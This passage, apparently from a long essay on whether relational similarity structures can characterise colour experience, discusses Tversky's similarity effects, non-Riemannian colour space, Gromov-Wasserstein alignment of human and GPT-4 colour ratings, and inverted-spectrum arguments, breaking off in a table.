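People's judgement of how similar two items are can also change when a different item in the set is replaced. Tversky showed people a drawing of a face with a neutral expression and asked which of three other faces was most like it. Two of the three were always the same, one frowning and one smiling. When the third face was also smiling, 44 per cent chose the frowning face and 42 per cent the original smiling one. When the third face was frowning, 12 per cent chose the original frowning face and 80 per cent the smiling one. Tversky suggests that people sort the faces into groups and then give more weight to the features that distinguish the groups.

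He found a similar effect with countries. Participants chose which of three countries was most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent chose Hungary. This shift was much larger than the average of 9 percentage points across 20 such sets.

Judgements also depend on whether people are asked about similarity or difference. In one group, 67 per cent judged West and East Germany more similar than Ceylon and Nepal. In another, 70 per cent judged the two Germanies more *different* than Ceylon and Nepal. Tversky concludes that shared features count for more when people judge similarity than when they judge difference. Researchers therefore can't always turn similarity ratings into dissimilarities by reversing the scale, although he found that the two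 kinds of rating were usually almost perfect opposites.

*Respects for Similarity* quotes an argument by Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin that if feature weights vary in this way, there is no unique answer to how similar two things are. Whether this is a problem for structuralism depends on which relations fix the character of an experience. On Fleming and Shea's whole-structure view, replacing one face in a display doesn't change the relevant relations, so the shift must come from the judgement. On the instantiated-relations view, replacing a face changes which experiences the person has, so the similarity of the other faces might really change. A supporter of this view should compare two people only when both are looking at the same display.

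### Testing the triangle inequality

In 1977, Tversky adapted an example from William James to argue against the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics at the time, but Jamaica is not at all similar to Russia. If the dissimilarities for these three pairs were 2, 3 and 9, the triangle inequality would fail, since 9 is more than 2 + 3.

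But these numbers are evidence against the axiom only if their sizes are meaningful, not just their order. Adding 4 to each gives 6, 7 and 13, which have the same order and satisfy the triangle inequality. Adding a large enough constant makes any symmetric table satisfy it. Purely ordinal judgements therefore can't refute the triangle inequality, and neither can judgements on an interval scale, because its zero is arbitrary.

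Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, made the axiom testable by combining it with another assumption, segmental additivity, which requires distances to add up along the segment that joins two points. Their studies used items that vary in two separate ways, including house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms. For example, suppose plant *a* has a low pot and short leaves, plant *c* has a tall pot and long leaves, and plant *p* has a tall pot and short leaves. Let *b* be a plant between *a* and *c*, with a medium pot and medium leaves. Then:

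1. By segmental additivity, *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*) = *d*(*a*, *c*) if *b* lies on the segment from *a* to *c*.
2. By the triangle inequality, *d*(*a*, *c*) ≤ *d*(*a*, *p*) + *d*(*p*, *c*).
3. So *d*(*a*, *b*) and *d*(*b*, *c*) can't both be larger than *d*(*a*, *p*) and *d*(*p*, *c*) respectively.

The conclusion concerns only which differences are larger, so ordinal judgements can refute it. Tversky and Gati expected violations because *p* shares its leaves with *a* and its pot with *c*, while *b* shares neither feature with *a* or *c*. Under what they call the coincidence hypothesis, items that differ on two dimensions are more dissimilar than their differences on each dimension would predict.

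A violation shows that at least one of the two assumptions is false, and one can always keep the triangle inequality by giving up the other. But no map can then have distances that add up along straight lines and also have the same order as the judgements. Without such a map, a structuralist can't recover the sizes of differences from their order. Judgements of colours may be less prone to violations than judgements of plants, since it is hard to attend to the lightness of a colour and ignore its saturation. Tversky notes that people sometimes find it hard to judge the overall similarity of items with separate attributes, and judge by one attribute instead.

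### Do small colour differences add up to large ones?

Colour scientists have long assumed that human similarity judgements form a metric space. In a Riemannian space, a local rule gives the size of each tiny step from any point. The length of a path is the sum of the sizes of its steps, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them, called a geodesic. If *b* lies on the geodesic from *a* to *c*, then *d*(*a*, *c*) must equal *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*).

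Bujack, Teti and colleagues (2022), in *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space*, report that people perceive large colour differences as smaller than the sum of the small differences along the way, an effect they call diminishing returns. Suppose two neighbouring steps of grey each have size 1 and the whole difference has size 1.6. No local rule for measuring distance can then make the grey line a shortest path, because distances along a shortest path add up. The triangle inequality still holds, since 1.6 is less than 2. A colour space can therefore be non-Riemannian and still be a metric space.

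In the experiment, people saw three greys at a time and chose which of two was more similar to the third. Brainard explains in *Proximity matters* that the researchers fitted two models to the answers. In the first, distances along the line of greys had to add up. The second added a function that could shrink or stretch each distance before the model predicted a judgement. The second model was substantially better at predicting answers left out of the fitting, and its function compressed large distances.

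This evidence is indirect, because compressing all distances by the same increasing function never changes which of two is larger, so the order of the differences along one line can't reveal the compression. The estimate of compression comes instead from how often people's answers vary. If people find it harder to compare two large differences than two small ones, the model compresses the large ones. This assumes that judgements are equally noisy at every size. If the noise increased with the size of the difference, distances that add up could produce the same pattern. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* cites some evidence against this alternative from earlier work, in which judgements did not always become more variable at larger distances.

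Brainard raises two other concerns. The researchers assumed, plausibly but without testing, that the shortest path between two greys passes only through greys. They also pooled answers collected online from many people, and he thinks the pooled data might be non-Riemannian even if each person's colour space is Riemannian. The second concern is serious for structuralists, because their theory is about the structure of each person's experience.

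When the result appeared, Bujack told Los Alamos National Laboratory that ordinary geometry might still work with an added function that shrinks long distances. In *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, Stark, Turton and Bujack (2025) tested whether one such function would work for all colours. They had 755 people compare colours along a line from green to pink and another from blue to orange, and collected about 120 answers for each set of three colours. Both lines showed diminishing returns, but a function fitted to one line predicted answers on the other less well, so the correction depends on where the colours lie in the space as well as how far apart they are. However, people learned after each trial whether their answer was "correct", which could have taught them to follow the experimenters' scale instead of reporting how the colours looked.

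In the new geometry, researchers can still define colours by their relations. In *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space*, Bujack, Stark and colleagues (2025) define hue, saturation and lightness entirely from a metric of perceived similarity, as Hermann von Helmholtz had hoped. They replace straight lines with geodesics in the definition of hue. They define the neutral axis by taking the colour closest to black on each surface of equal lightness, a definition that works only in a non-Riemannian space.

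Diminishing returns weaken the argument that order equivalence nearly amounts to isometry up to scale. Two people could have the same order of differences between greys even if their large differences shrink by different amounts. A dense set of greys would reveal the same underlying scale for both. But if felt differences have sizes, the proportions between those sizes would not match, so the two people's experiences would be order equivalent without being isometric up to scale.

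### Options for structuralists

Researchers usually deal with asymmetry by averaging the ratings for the two directions. This gives a symmetric table, but it discards information about the special role of focal colours. Suppose one person rates off-red to red as 2 and red to off-red as 4, and another gives the opposite ratings. Both averages are 3, so the difference between these people disappears.

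Averaging doesn't remove bias either. In Krumhansl's model, the average still contains the density around both items. If researchers also ask people to rate identical pairs, they can subtract that part:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = ½[*j*(*a*, *b*) + *j*(*b*, *a*)] − ½[*j*(*a*, *a*) + *j*(*b*, *b*)].

The correction works because the model attributes any judged difference between identical items to density. Researchers can't apply it if they fill the diagonal with zeros instead of asking participants to compare each item with itself.

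Someone who thinks the asymmetry belongs to experience needs a model that records dissimilarity in both directions. In 2022, Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Steven Phillips and Hayato Saigo proposed modelling experiences as an enriched category. An ordinary category has objects and arrows between them, and an arrow from *a* to *b* can be combined with one from *b* to *c*. In the enriched version, the arrows from *a* to *b* are replaced by a number for the dissimilarity from *a* to *b*, which may differ from the number for *b* to *a*. The Yoneda lemma then implies that an experience's relations to all the others characterise it up to isomorphism, which is close to what structuralists believe. But the rule for combining arrows becomes the triangle inequality, so the proposal accommodates the asymmetry in Rosch's colours more easily than violations of the triangle inequality.

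Samir Chowdhury and Facundo Mémoli have extended the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to compare such structures. Their version applies to networks with arbitrary weights, which need not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality. The formula stays the same, with the sum running over ordered pairs. For the two people above, matching red with red gives a penalty of 2, while matching one person's red with the other's off-red gives 0. The method preserves the asymmetry, but a difference in bias would also count as evidence that the two people's colours correspond differently. A researcher needs some reason to think that the asymmetry is not merely a habit of judgement before using this method.

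The remaining option is to restrict the claim to small differences. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* finds that barely detectable differences fit a locally Euclidean metric, while larger ones do not fit a Euclidean geometry for the whole space. Large differences also often cross the boundary between colour categories, and *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports that the influence of categories grows with the size of the difference. Under this restriction, two people would share a structure if some way of matching their colours preserved all the small differences around every colour.

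Even this restriction would not give structuralists an agreed standard, since *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* notes that colour space still has no generally accepted perceptual metric. The restriction also has a serious drawback, because it leaves out large differences, such as the one between red and green. Adding up small steps gives a length for the path from red to green, but if diminishing returns are real, that length does not measure how different the two colours look.

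## What have label-free comparisons of colour experience found?

Researchers have used dissimilarity ratings to compare people's colour experience, despite doubts about whether ratings behave like distances. The laboratories of Masafumi Oizumi at the University of Tokyo and Naotsugu Tsuchiya at Monash University call the relational structure they estimate from such ratings a "qualia structure". In the laboratories' main colour study, *Is my "red" your "red"?* (*iScience*, 2025), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested whether a computer could align the colour structures of different groups of people using only the distances within each structure, without information about which colour was which.

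### From ratings to a matching rate

Kawakita and colleagues recruited people online and kept 426 with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind. The colour-blind group came from 548 volunteers who said they were colour-blind. The researchers checked them with a version of the Ishihara test, in which people try to read numbers made of coloured dots. They excluded volunteers who could read most of the standard plates. They also excluded those who failed altered plates that colour-blind people can read, since those volunteers might have been pretending. These checks and others for inattention removed more than half of the 548. Most of the rest probably had some form of red–green colour blindness.

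Participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled the ratings of 128 randomly chosen people with the same type of colour vision, and analysed each group as if it were one observer:

1. They took 75 ratings from each person, which gave 9,600 for the group, or about two for each pair of colours.
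2. They assigned each colour a point in a space of 20 dimensions and adjusted the points until the straight-line distances between them came as close as possible to the ratings. A penalty on large coordinates removed dimensions that the ratings didn't support.
3. They entered the distances between these points in a dissimilarity matrix.
4. They ran GWOT on the matrices of two groups, without colour labels. They repeated the search 200 times with different settings of ε and random starting plans, and kept the plan with the smallest Gromov-Wasserstein distance.
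5. They put the labels back and counted how many colours in one group had most of their weight on the same colour in the other.

The last step gives the top-1 matching rate. The top-5 rate also counts a colour as matched if its correct partner is among the five with the most weight.

The second step makes the matrices satisfy the metric axioms even if the ratings did not. Participants also rated some colours against themselves. Krumhansl's correction for density requires these ratings, but the fitting discards them because every point is at distance 0 from itself.

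### Typical and colour-blind groups

The researchers drew 20 random pairs of groups for each comparison. The table gives average matching rates over the 20 pairs, and the Pearson correlation between the two matrices in one example pair:

| Groups compared | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Correlation in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% | 0.91 |
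| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% | |

Within each population, the matching paired about half of the colours correctly, and for nearly all the others the right partner was among the five most likely. Between the populations, the matching was little better than guessing. This may be because the fitted coordinates place reddish and greenish colours close together for the colour-blind group and far apart for the typical group, though the two arrangements look similar overall.

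The successful matches mainly test the method, and Kawakita and colleagues describe them as a positive control. Two random halves of a large population will have similar averages even if its members differ a lot from one another. The 20 colour-blind comparisons are not independent tests, because each divides 256 of the same 257 participants into two groups of 128. The researchers also tried groups of 16, 32 and 64 people, but the matching was clearly above chance in every draw only with groups of 128. They estimate that comparing two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each.

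The mismatch between the populations is more informative, since random splitting can't explain it. However, the two populations used slightly different scales. Typical participants' scale ran from 0 to 7, while colour-blind participants' ran from −4 to +4 without a zero. Both have eight options, but people may use the middle or the ends differently, which would change the distances. It's hard to see how this could have brought reds and greens together in particular, so the populations very probably differ in structure.

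### Equal correlations with different matches

Kawakita and colleagues showed with simulations that two structures can have a correlation of about 0.7 whether or not they match. GWOT matched some simulated pairs with that correlation almost perfectly and others no better than chance. A researcher who had used only RSA might have concluded from the correlation of 0.66 that typical and colour-blind people have broadly similar colour structures, without learning whether those structures match.

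This can happen because large differences between broad groups of items dominate a correlation, while matching individual items often depends on small differences within those groups. Suppose six items lie on a line in two clusters, at 0, 1 and 3 and at 20, 21 and 23. A second system has the same six positions, but the item at 0 has moved to 1, the item at 1 to 3, and the item at 3 to 0, and the items in the other cluster have rotated in the same way. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.96, because the wide gap between the clusters remains. But GWOT pairs each item with the one now in its old position, so the matching rate is 0. Systems A and B from the earlier example have a lower correlation, 0.87, but a matching rate of 100 per cent.

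In the six-item example, every item still goes to the right cluster. Researchers measure this with a category matching rate, the share of items whose partner belongs to the right category. Unlike a correlation, the plan can thus show what kind of correspondence there is. *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience* distinguishes one-to-one, group-to-group and shifted mappings.

A matching rate of 0 doesn't mean that the two structures are different. The six-item systems A and C also have a matching rate of 0, but they differ only in which stimulus has which place.

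### GPT-4 and a standard colour space

In 2023, Raja Marjieh and colleagues reported correlations of up to 0.8 between the colour similarity judgements of people and language models, using 23 colours. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2024), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked whether such a correlation means that the individual colours match. They used similarity ratings for pairs of 93 colours from the same 426 typical and 257 colour-blind participants, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs. The models received only hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages.

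The researchers added two simple baselines. RGB describes a colour by the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen emits, and LAB is a standard colour space meant to approximate perceived differences. The table compares each structure with that of people with typical colour vision:

| Structure | Spearman correlation | Top-1 matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
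| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Both language models are now several generations old, so we can't infer from their scores how current models would do. The contrast between the two columns is of more lasting interest. GPT-4 and LAB have similar correlations with human ratings, but GPT-4 matches 85 of the 93 colours and LAB only four. LAB also has a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but a lower matching rate.

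GPT-4's 91.4 per cent and the 51 per cent for two groups of people don't show that GPT-4 was more like people than people are like each other, because the two figures come from different kinds of comparison. The human matrix in the 2024 study averaged the answers of all 426 participants, or about 16 people for each pair of colours. The groups of 128 had about two ratings for each pair, so their matrices were much noisier. The studies also processed the ratings differently, since the earlier one used the averages directly without fitting coordinates first.

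LAB's low matching rate may also come from how it scales large colour differences, rather than from a lack of fine detail. The experiments on diminishing returns suggest that people compress these differences. If so, LAB could get much of their order right, which is all that Spearman's correlation measures, but get their sizes wrong. One could test this by rescaling the LAB distances to follow the overall curve of the human ratings and then running GWOT again. A sharp rise in the matching rate would mean that LAB and human judgements differ mainly in how they scale large differences.

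Kawakita and colleagues based GPT-4's high matching rate on its answers and could not examine its internal representations. They also note that the participants came from an English-speaking region and that the models presumably learned mostly from English text, so a shared language may have contributed to the match. A version of GPT-4 given colour patches instead of colour codes produced similar results, with a slightly lower matching rate.

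GPT-4's success with codes also strengthens the worry that people rate colours partly from what they know about them. The colour-blind participants are some evidence against this, since their ratings placed reddish and greenish colours close together even though they presumably know that red and green are supposed to be very different. But they could have applied this knowledge only if they recognised which disc was red and which was green. So their ratings show that judgements depend on what people can tell apart, but don't rule out that people who can identify every colour also use what they know.

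### Objects, emotions and materials

The Tokyo laboratory has since applied the method to other kinds of judgement. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) used pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. They estimated the human structure from 4.7 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures, and compared it with the internal responses of 27 image networks.

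Some of the networks had learned to name the object in a picture, some had learned from pictures alone, and others, called CLIP models, had learned which captions go with which pictures. RSA hardly distinguished them, with correlations of about 0.4 for the naming networks and most of those trained on pictures alone, and about 0.5 for the CLIP models. GWOT distinguished them clearly. Several CLIP models matched around 20 per cent of the objects, and one matched 26 per cent, compared with about 0.05 per cent by chance. No network trained on pictures alone did better than chance. The best CLIP models also placed about half of the objects in the right category, compared with about 15 per cent by chance.

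Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information is important for acquiring precise object representations. The result may also reflect the task people were given, since they can use knowledge gained through language to choose the odd one out among a dog, a wolf and a kettle. A network trained with captions could then match human judgements better without having a structure closer to that of visual experience.

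Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025) compared emotions in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*. In one of their datasets, people had watched 550 clips and rated what they felt, with about four people rating each of 80 emotions. The researchers split these ratings in half to see how well human structures match each other. They then asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is also no longer current, to estimate people's emotional responses to the same clips.

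| Compared structures | Correlation of matrices | Clips matched | Matched by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the human ratings | 0.86 | 16.4% | 66% |
| People and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.56 | 2.4% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled human ratings | about 0 | 1.0–1.2% | 17–19% |

Gemini grouped clips by emotion much as people do but rarely matched them individually. It did badly when a clip's meaning depended on context. In one clip, a man kisses a pregnant woman and then repeatedly pushes her against a wall. Viewers reported negative emotions, while Gemini estimated high levels of "romantic" and "sexy". Asanuma and colleagues found a similar gap with a second set of 2,184 clips, where Gemini matched 1.7 per cent individually and 54.6 per cent by category. Gemini was estimating what people feel, so even a perfect score would have measured its knowledge of human emotions, not any emotions of its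 own.

Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024), in *The similarity structures between visual judgment and verbal description align*, compared visual judgements of materials with verbal descriptions of them. The two similarity structures matched by broad category but not stimulus by stimulus. A structure estimated from descriptions may therefore lack detail that people can see, which is a reason for caution about using text to study visual experience.

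The method also works on brain recordings. Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, compared responses to natural scenes in mice and humans. They found common structures in the same brain area across individuals, but they could also align different higher visual areas with each other. This makes it harder to use the structural constraint to locate the basis of an experience, because several areas might fit the experience's structure about equally well.

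### Different structure or a failed search?

When GWOT finds few correct matches, researchers can use the labels afterwards to check whether the search missed a better plan. They pair every item with itself and calculate the Gromov-Wasserstein penalty for that plan. If the penalty is smaller than that of the plan from the search, the search failed to find the best plan. If it is larger, a different matching fits the distances better than the labelled one, and a longer search would not change this.

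A failed search is unlikely to fully explain the poor matching between typical and colour-blind people. The same procedure with the same number of runs worked within each population, and the plans with the smallest distances between the populations had low matching rates. Kawakita and colleagues also report that the Gromov-Wasserstein distance was consistently larger between the populations than within them, but this is not decisive, because a search that misses the best plan also returns too large a distance. The labelled correlations are better evidence because they involve no search. In the example groups, they are lower between the populations (0.66) than within them (0.88 and 0.91), so the structures differ in these examples even if GWOT missed the best plan.

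A tiny change in the distances can cause a large change in the matching rate. Suppose two people rate the four colours used earlier. One rates red–green as 9 and orange–blue as 8.8, the other rates them as 8.8 and 9, and all their other ratings agree. The best plan pairs red with orange and green with blue, so the matching rate is 0, although the two people differ by only 0.2 on each of two pairs. If they had agreed on those pairs as well, the rate would have been 100 per cent. The fall from 51 to 3.8 per cent therefore does not mean that typical and colour-blind people have almost nothing in common.

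In the experiment on objects, the plan with the smallest distance was not always the most informative. For many networks trained with words or labels, that plan was no better than chance, but the search had also found plans that matched about 10 per cent of the objects. The researchers discarded these better plans because they kept only the one with the smallest distance. For networks trained on pictures alone, the best plan found at any point matched only 1.46 per cent.

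Choosing a plan by its matching rate uses the labels, so the comparison is no longer label-free. Takahashi and colleagues allowed for this by generating 500 random plans, keeping the one with the most matches, and repeating this 1,000 times to find the score expected by chance. Random plans are probably too easy to beat, because even GWOT's wrong plans tend to keep similar items together. The researchers also tested untrained networks, which are a fairer baseline because they go through the same search.

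### Allen's objection

Kawakita and colleagues regard matching structures as necessary for having the same experiences, but not sufficient. In *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023*, their reply to a review by Moharramipour and Lau, they reject the claim that people with identical similarity relations must have identical qualia, and distinguish it from the claim that people with identical qualia must have identical similarity relations. A 2025 University of Tokyo press release calls the question of whether we see colours the same way "impossible to answer at present".

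Even the necessary condition must allow for some mismatch. Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that if two structures do not map onto each other exactly, the two people must have different experiences. But typical groups matched only half of their colours exactly. Taken literally, the conjecture implies that these groups differ in experience, but noise in the ratings could explain the mismatches. The conjecture should therefore apply to the true structures of experience, which researchers have only estimated.

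In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen criticises a more ambitious reading of the research. He notes that *New Scientist* called the study "the strongest evidence yet" that people share experiences of colour. He takes the study's hypothesis to be that two people's colour experiences are identical if and only if their structures are the same. He objects that language models can produce colour structures that match those of typical people, and that it doesn't follow that the models have conscious experiences of colour.

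This is a good objection to treating a match as sufficient, but Kawakita and colleagues make the same point, using the language-model result as their example. A structuralist can accept it too, since sameness of structure was never meant to settle whether a system is conscious.

Allen's other objection concerns holism, the idea that a single difference changes relations throughout a structure. If you see red differently from me, you then also see every other colour differently. Allen thinks this could be so even if our structures remain the same. Fink and colleagues accept that a local difference spreads, while the instantiated-relations view limits the spread to colours a person is experiencing together.

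The possibility that all our colour experiences differ but have the same structure is harder to rule out. A label-free comparison can detect a difference only if it changes the distances between colours or which stimulus occupies which position. If your experiences differed from mine without changing either, our matching rate could still be 100 per cent. A committed structuralist denies that this would be a difference in experience at all. Researchers who treat structure only as evidence of experience can't rule it out by collecting more ratings or testing more colours.

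## Can matching structures rule out an inverted spectrum?

In 1689 John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person as a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. Both people would have learned the words "blue" and "yellow" from the same flowers, so they would use them alike, and Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference. Philosophers call this an inverted spectrum and now usually swap red with green. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block largely popularized such cases. *Content, Character and Color I* describes a view that allows them, on which the character of a colour experience is only contingently related to the colour it represents.

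Suppose that you and I have the same range of colour experiences, but that I have the experience σ(*a*) whenever you have the experience *a*. Our dissimilarity matrices are equal if

*d*(σ(*a*), σ(*b*)) = *d*(*a*, *b*) for all colours *a* and *b*.

In other words, σ must be an automorphism of colour space. A comparison of structures can miss a red-green swap only if colour space has a symmetry that maps red to green. Without one, a label-free comparison could reveal the inversion by pairing your experience of tomatoes with my experience of grass.

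### Which inversions would nobody notice?

If 24 hues are spaced evenly around a perfect circle, 15 degrees apart, rotating the circle by any multiple of 15 degrees keeps every distance the same. This gives 24 matchings, including the one that leaves every hue in place. Flipping the circle before rotating it gives another 24. Because of these symmetries, all 48 matchings have a Gromov-Wasserstein penalty of 0. The correct matching pairs all 24 hues with themselves, 12 of the flipped matchings each pair two hues with themselves, and the other 35 matchings pair none. An algorithm that returned one of the 48 at random would therefore get one hue in 24 right on average, no better than guessing.

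If red is opposite green and yellow is opposite blue, two of the 48 matchings map red to green. One is a half-turn, which also swaps yellow with blue, and the other is a flip that leaves yellow and blue where they are.

Palmer, in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, tests candidate inversions by asking whether someone who had one would ever judge colours differently from other people. He begins with a literal reversal of the rainbow, which takes red to purple and yellow to a greenish blue. This flips the hue circle, preserving every similarity between hues. But people also agree about which colours look like mixtures. Orange looks both reddish and yellowish, whereas one shade of red contains no trace of any other colour. Red, yellow, green and blue each have such a pure shade, called a unique hue. Someone with a reversed rainbow would experience unique red when looking at a sample that everyone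 else calls purple. They would say that purple is pure and red is a mixture, which would reveal the inversion.

An undetectable inversion must therefore take unique hues to unique hues. If these are a quarter-turn apart, only eight of the 48 matchings do so, including the trivial one. Palmer then adds lightness. The most saturated yellow is much lighter than the most saturated blue, so yellow can change places with blue only if light and dark also change places. Red and green can swap whether or not this happens. That leaves three inversions:

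| Inversion | What it swaps | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Red–green | Red with green | Orange and purple are basic colour categories, but yellow-green and blue-green are not |
| Blue–yellow and black–white | Blue with yellow, black with white | Dark yellow looks brown, but light blue still looks blue |
| Complete | All three pairs | Either of these asymmetries |

The categories come from Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 study of colour names across languages. English has eleven basic colour terms, including "pink" for light red, but has none for light green. Palmer argues that if the categories reflect how colours look, they break every remaining symmetry. To someone with red–green inversion, orange would look yellow-green and yellow-green would look orange. It should seem odd to them that English has a basic word for the first colour but not the second. Palmer isn't convinced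 that anyone would notice, since a lifetime of using the words might make them seem natural. He also notes that Russian apparently has a basic term for light blue, so some of these asymmetries may come from language. On Kleiner and Ludwig's test, a category boundary belongs to the structure of experience only if some aspect of experience changes when a colour crosses it.

Other asymmetries don't depend on names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. If there were ten in the first range and six in the second, a half-turn would have to send ten experiences to six places, and the inverted person would confuse samples that other people can tell apart. Red also seems warm and blue cool, and the philosopher C. L. Hardin has discussed whether this is more than a learned association with temperature.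 MacLaury (1999), in *Asymmetry among Hering primaries thwarts the Inverted spectrum argument*, adds that the purest examples of the six primary colours (the four unique hues, black and white) all differ in lightness. If so, even red–green inversion would affect which samples people choose as the best red and the best green.

The equal spacing of the unique hues is open to question. The Natural Color System, a standard arrangement of colours, places them a quarter-turn apart because it arranges hues by how much of each unique hue they seem to contain. The Munsell system, another standard, has five evenly spaced hues, one of them purple. The symmetries of a hue circle therefore depend on which relation among hues we use to draw it.

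Red–green inversion is the hardest to exclude, and there is a biological argument that some people have it. The eye distinguishes red from green by comparing signals from two types of cone cell, which contain different pigments. One genetic variant puts the second pigment in both types, another puts the first in both, and either alone causes red–green colour blindness. Someone with both variants would have the two pigments swapped. Palmer, who credits the argument to the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin, thinks such people should exist, although nobody has identified one. But if the brain learns which cones are which from the signals they send, a person with swapped pigments may still see colours just as others do.

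Given all these relations, human colour space probably has no exact symmetry that maps red to green. But the asymmetries that count against red–green inversion are small, and a researcher who records only rough similarities among hues could easily miss them.

### Palmer's isomorphism constraint

Symmetries matter only if both people have the same set of experiences, attached to stimuli in different ways. Palmer sees no reason to assume this. My colour space might be a shrunken copy of yours, and counting just noticeable differences would not reveal this if I were also more sensitive to small differences. My colour experiences might even be nothing like yours, or I might have none at all.

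He concludes that behaviour can specify experience only up to isomorphism, a conjecture he calls the isomorphism constraint. We can learn from behaviour that someone's red is more like their orange than their green, and that one shade of red looks pure to them, but not what any of these experiences is like. He compares this with projective geometry, where the axioms fix how the elements are related but not what they are. In three-dimensional space, one can exchange the words "point" and "plane" throughout the axioms and every theorem remains true.

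Biological measurements don't automatically overcome this limit. Researchers could find a difference between two brains but would have no independent measure of a difference in experience to relate it to. Palmer suggests testing one person before and after a change. He imagines a drug, "invertacillin", that swaps the pigments in two types of cone without affecting memory or the use of colour words. Someone who took it would presumably report that blood now looks green. Researchers could then look for people whose eyes are naturally in the state the drug produces. To infer what those people experience, researchers would have to assume that differences in experience result from biological differences and that they had accounted for all the relevant ones.

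The drug raises a difficulty for structuralists. If colour space had an exact red–green symmetry, the person's colours would have the same structure before and after taking it, yet the person would notice a change. A structuralist can reply that the person is comparing blood as it looks now with blood as they remember it, and that this comparison is also a relation between experiences, so the structure has to include relations across time. No such comparison connects your experience with mine, so the reply doesn't show that an inversion between two people would be a real difference.

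### What must a structuralist deny?

Sundström's *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion* (2002) summarises the usual argument from asymmetry. An undetectable inversion requires experiences with different intrinsic qualities but the same structure, and asymmetries among human colours are supposed to show that inverting them would change that structure. Defenders of inversion can respond in several ways.

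Defenders of the inverted spectrum can propose an inversion too small to detect. Swapping two neighbouring shades of teal, or shifting every hue by one degree, barely changes any of the distances between colours. A structuralist can accept such cases as small differences in both structure and experience, though no comparison of noisy ratings will exclude them. A near-symmetry is more troublesome, because it allows a large inversion that changes the distances only slightly. The structuralist can still say that this inversion is real and detectable in principle, but noise in the ratings could easily hide it.

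Defenders can also appeal to creatures whose colour space is symmetric. Shoemaker suggested black-and-white vision, in which every light grey has a dark counterpart. Block argued that even if human colours are asymmetric, there could be people with very similar visual experience who find it as natural to name light green as to name light red. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, and a possible creature works as a counterexample to that view as well as an actual one. Such a creature would count equally against the claim that structure fixes the character of every experience, because it could tell the two ends of its scale apart but nothing in the structure would determine which end is which.

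Structuralists can deny that such creatures are possible. In *Color and the Inverted Spectrum*, Kalderon and Hilbert (2000) claim that every possible version of the inverted spectrum argument is unsound, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes to them the view that every quality space must be asymmetrical. Even a scale of greys may be asymmetrical, because white is associated with bright light and black with shadow, where it is harder to see. But an asymmetry in one scale is no reason to think that every scale must be asymmetrical, so structuralists who take this route need an argument that covers every possible mind.

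The other option is to accept symmetric creatures but deny that two of them could be inverted relative to each other. On this view, there is no fact about whether one creature's light end is like the other's light end or like its dark end. The drawback is that structuralism then explains only how the two ends differ, not the character of each experience separately.

The most radical response keeps every relation between experiences but changes the experiences themselves, as when Palmer imagines colour experiences that are nothing like yours. Asymmetry doesn't rule this out, because the new experiences stand in the same asymmetric relations as the old ones. Anyone who thinks that the same structure is sufficient for the same experience has to deny that this is possible. Harrison (1999) denies it in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, arguing that nobody can coherently specify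 two different sets of experiences with exactly the same relations. But anyone who takes this view must also accept that if a set of sounds stood in all the relations that colours do, hearing them would be seeing colours.

*Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) suggests a way to make this easier to accept. It holds that the nature of colour experience also depends on relations to things outside colour space. Sounds would then have to share colours' relations to shapes, surfaces and everything else we experience, and it is less obvious that they could and still be sounds. But colour similarity ratings would then cover only part of the structure, so a perfect match between two sets of ratings would not guarantee the same experience.

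Structuralists who treat sameness of structure only as necessary for sameness of experience, or as evidence of it, don't have to deny any of these possibilities. They can accept Palmer's constraint as a limit on what comparisons can establish.

### Laxer criteria admit more inversions

Whether an inversion escapes detection also depends on how much of the structure has to match. The four colours rated earlier, with dissimilarities of 2 for red–orange, 4 for green–blue, 7 for red–blue and orange–green, and 9 for red–green and orange–blue, illustrate this:

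| What must stay the same | Rearrangements, including the trivial one | Can red go to green? |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | 2 | No |
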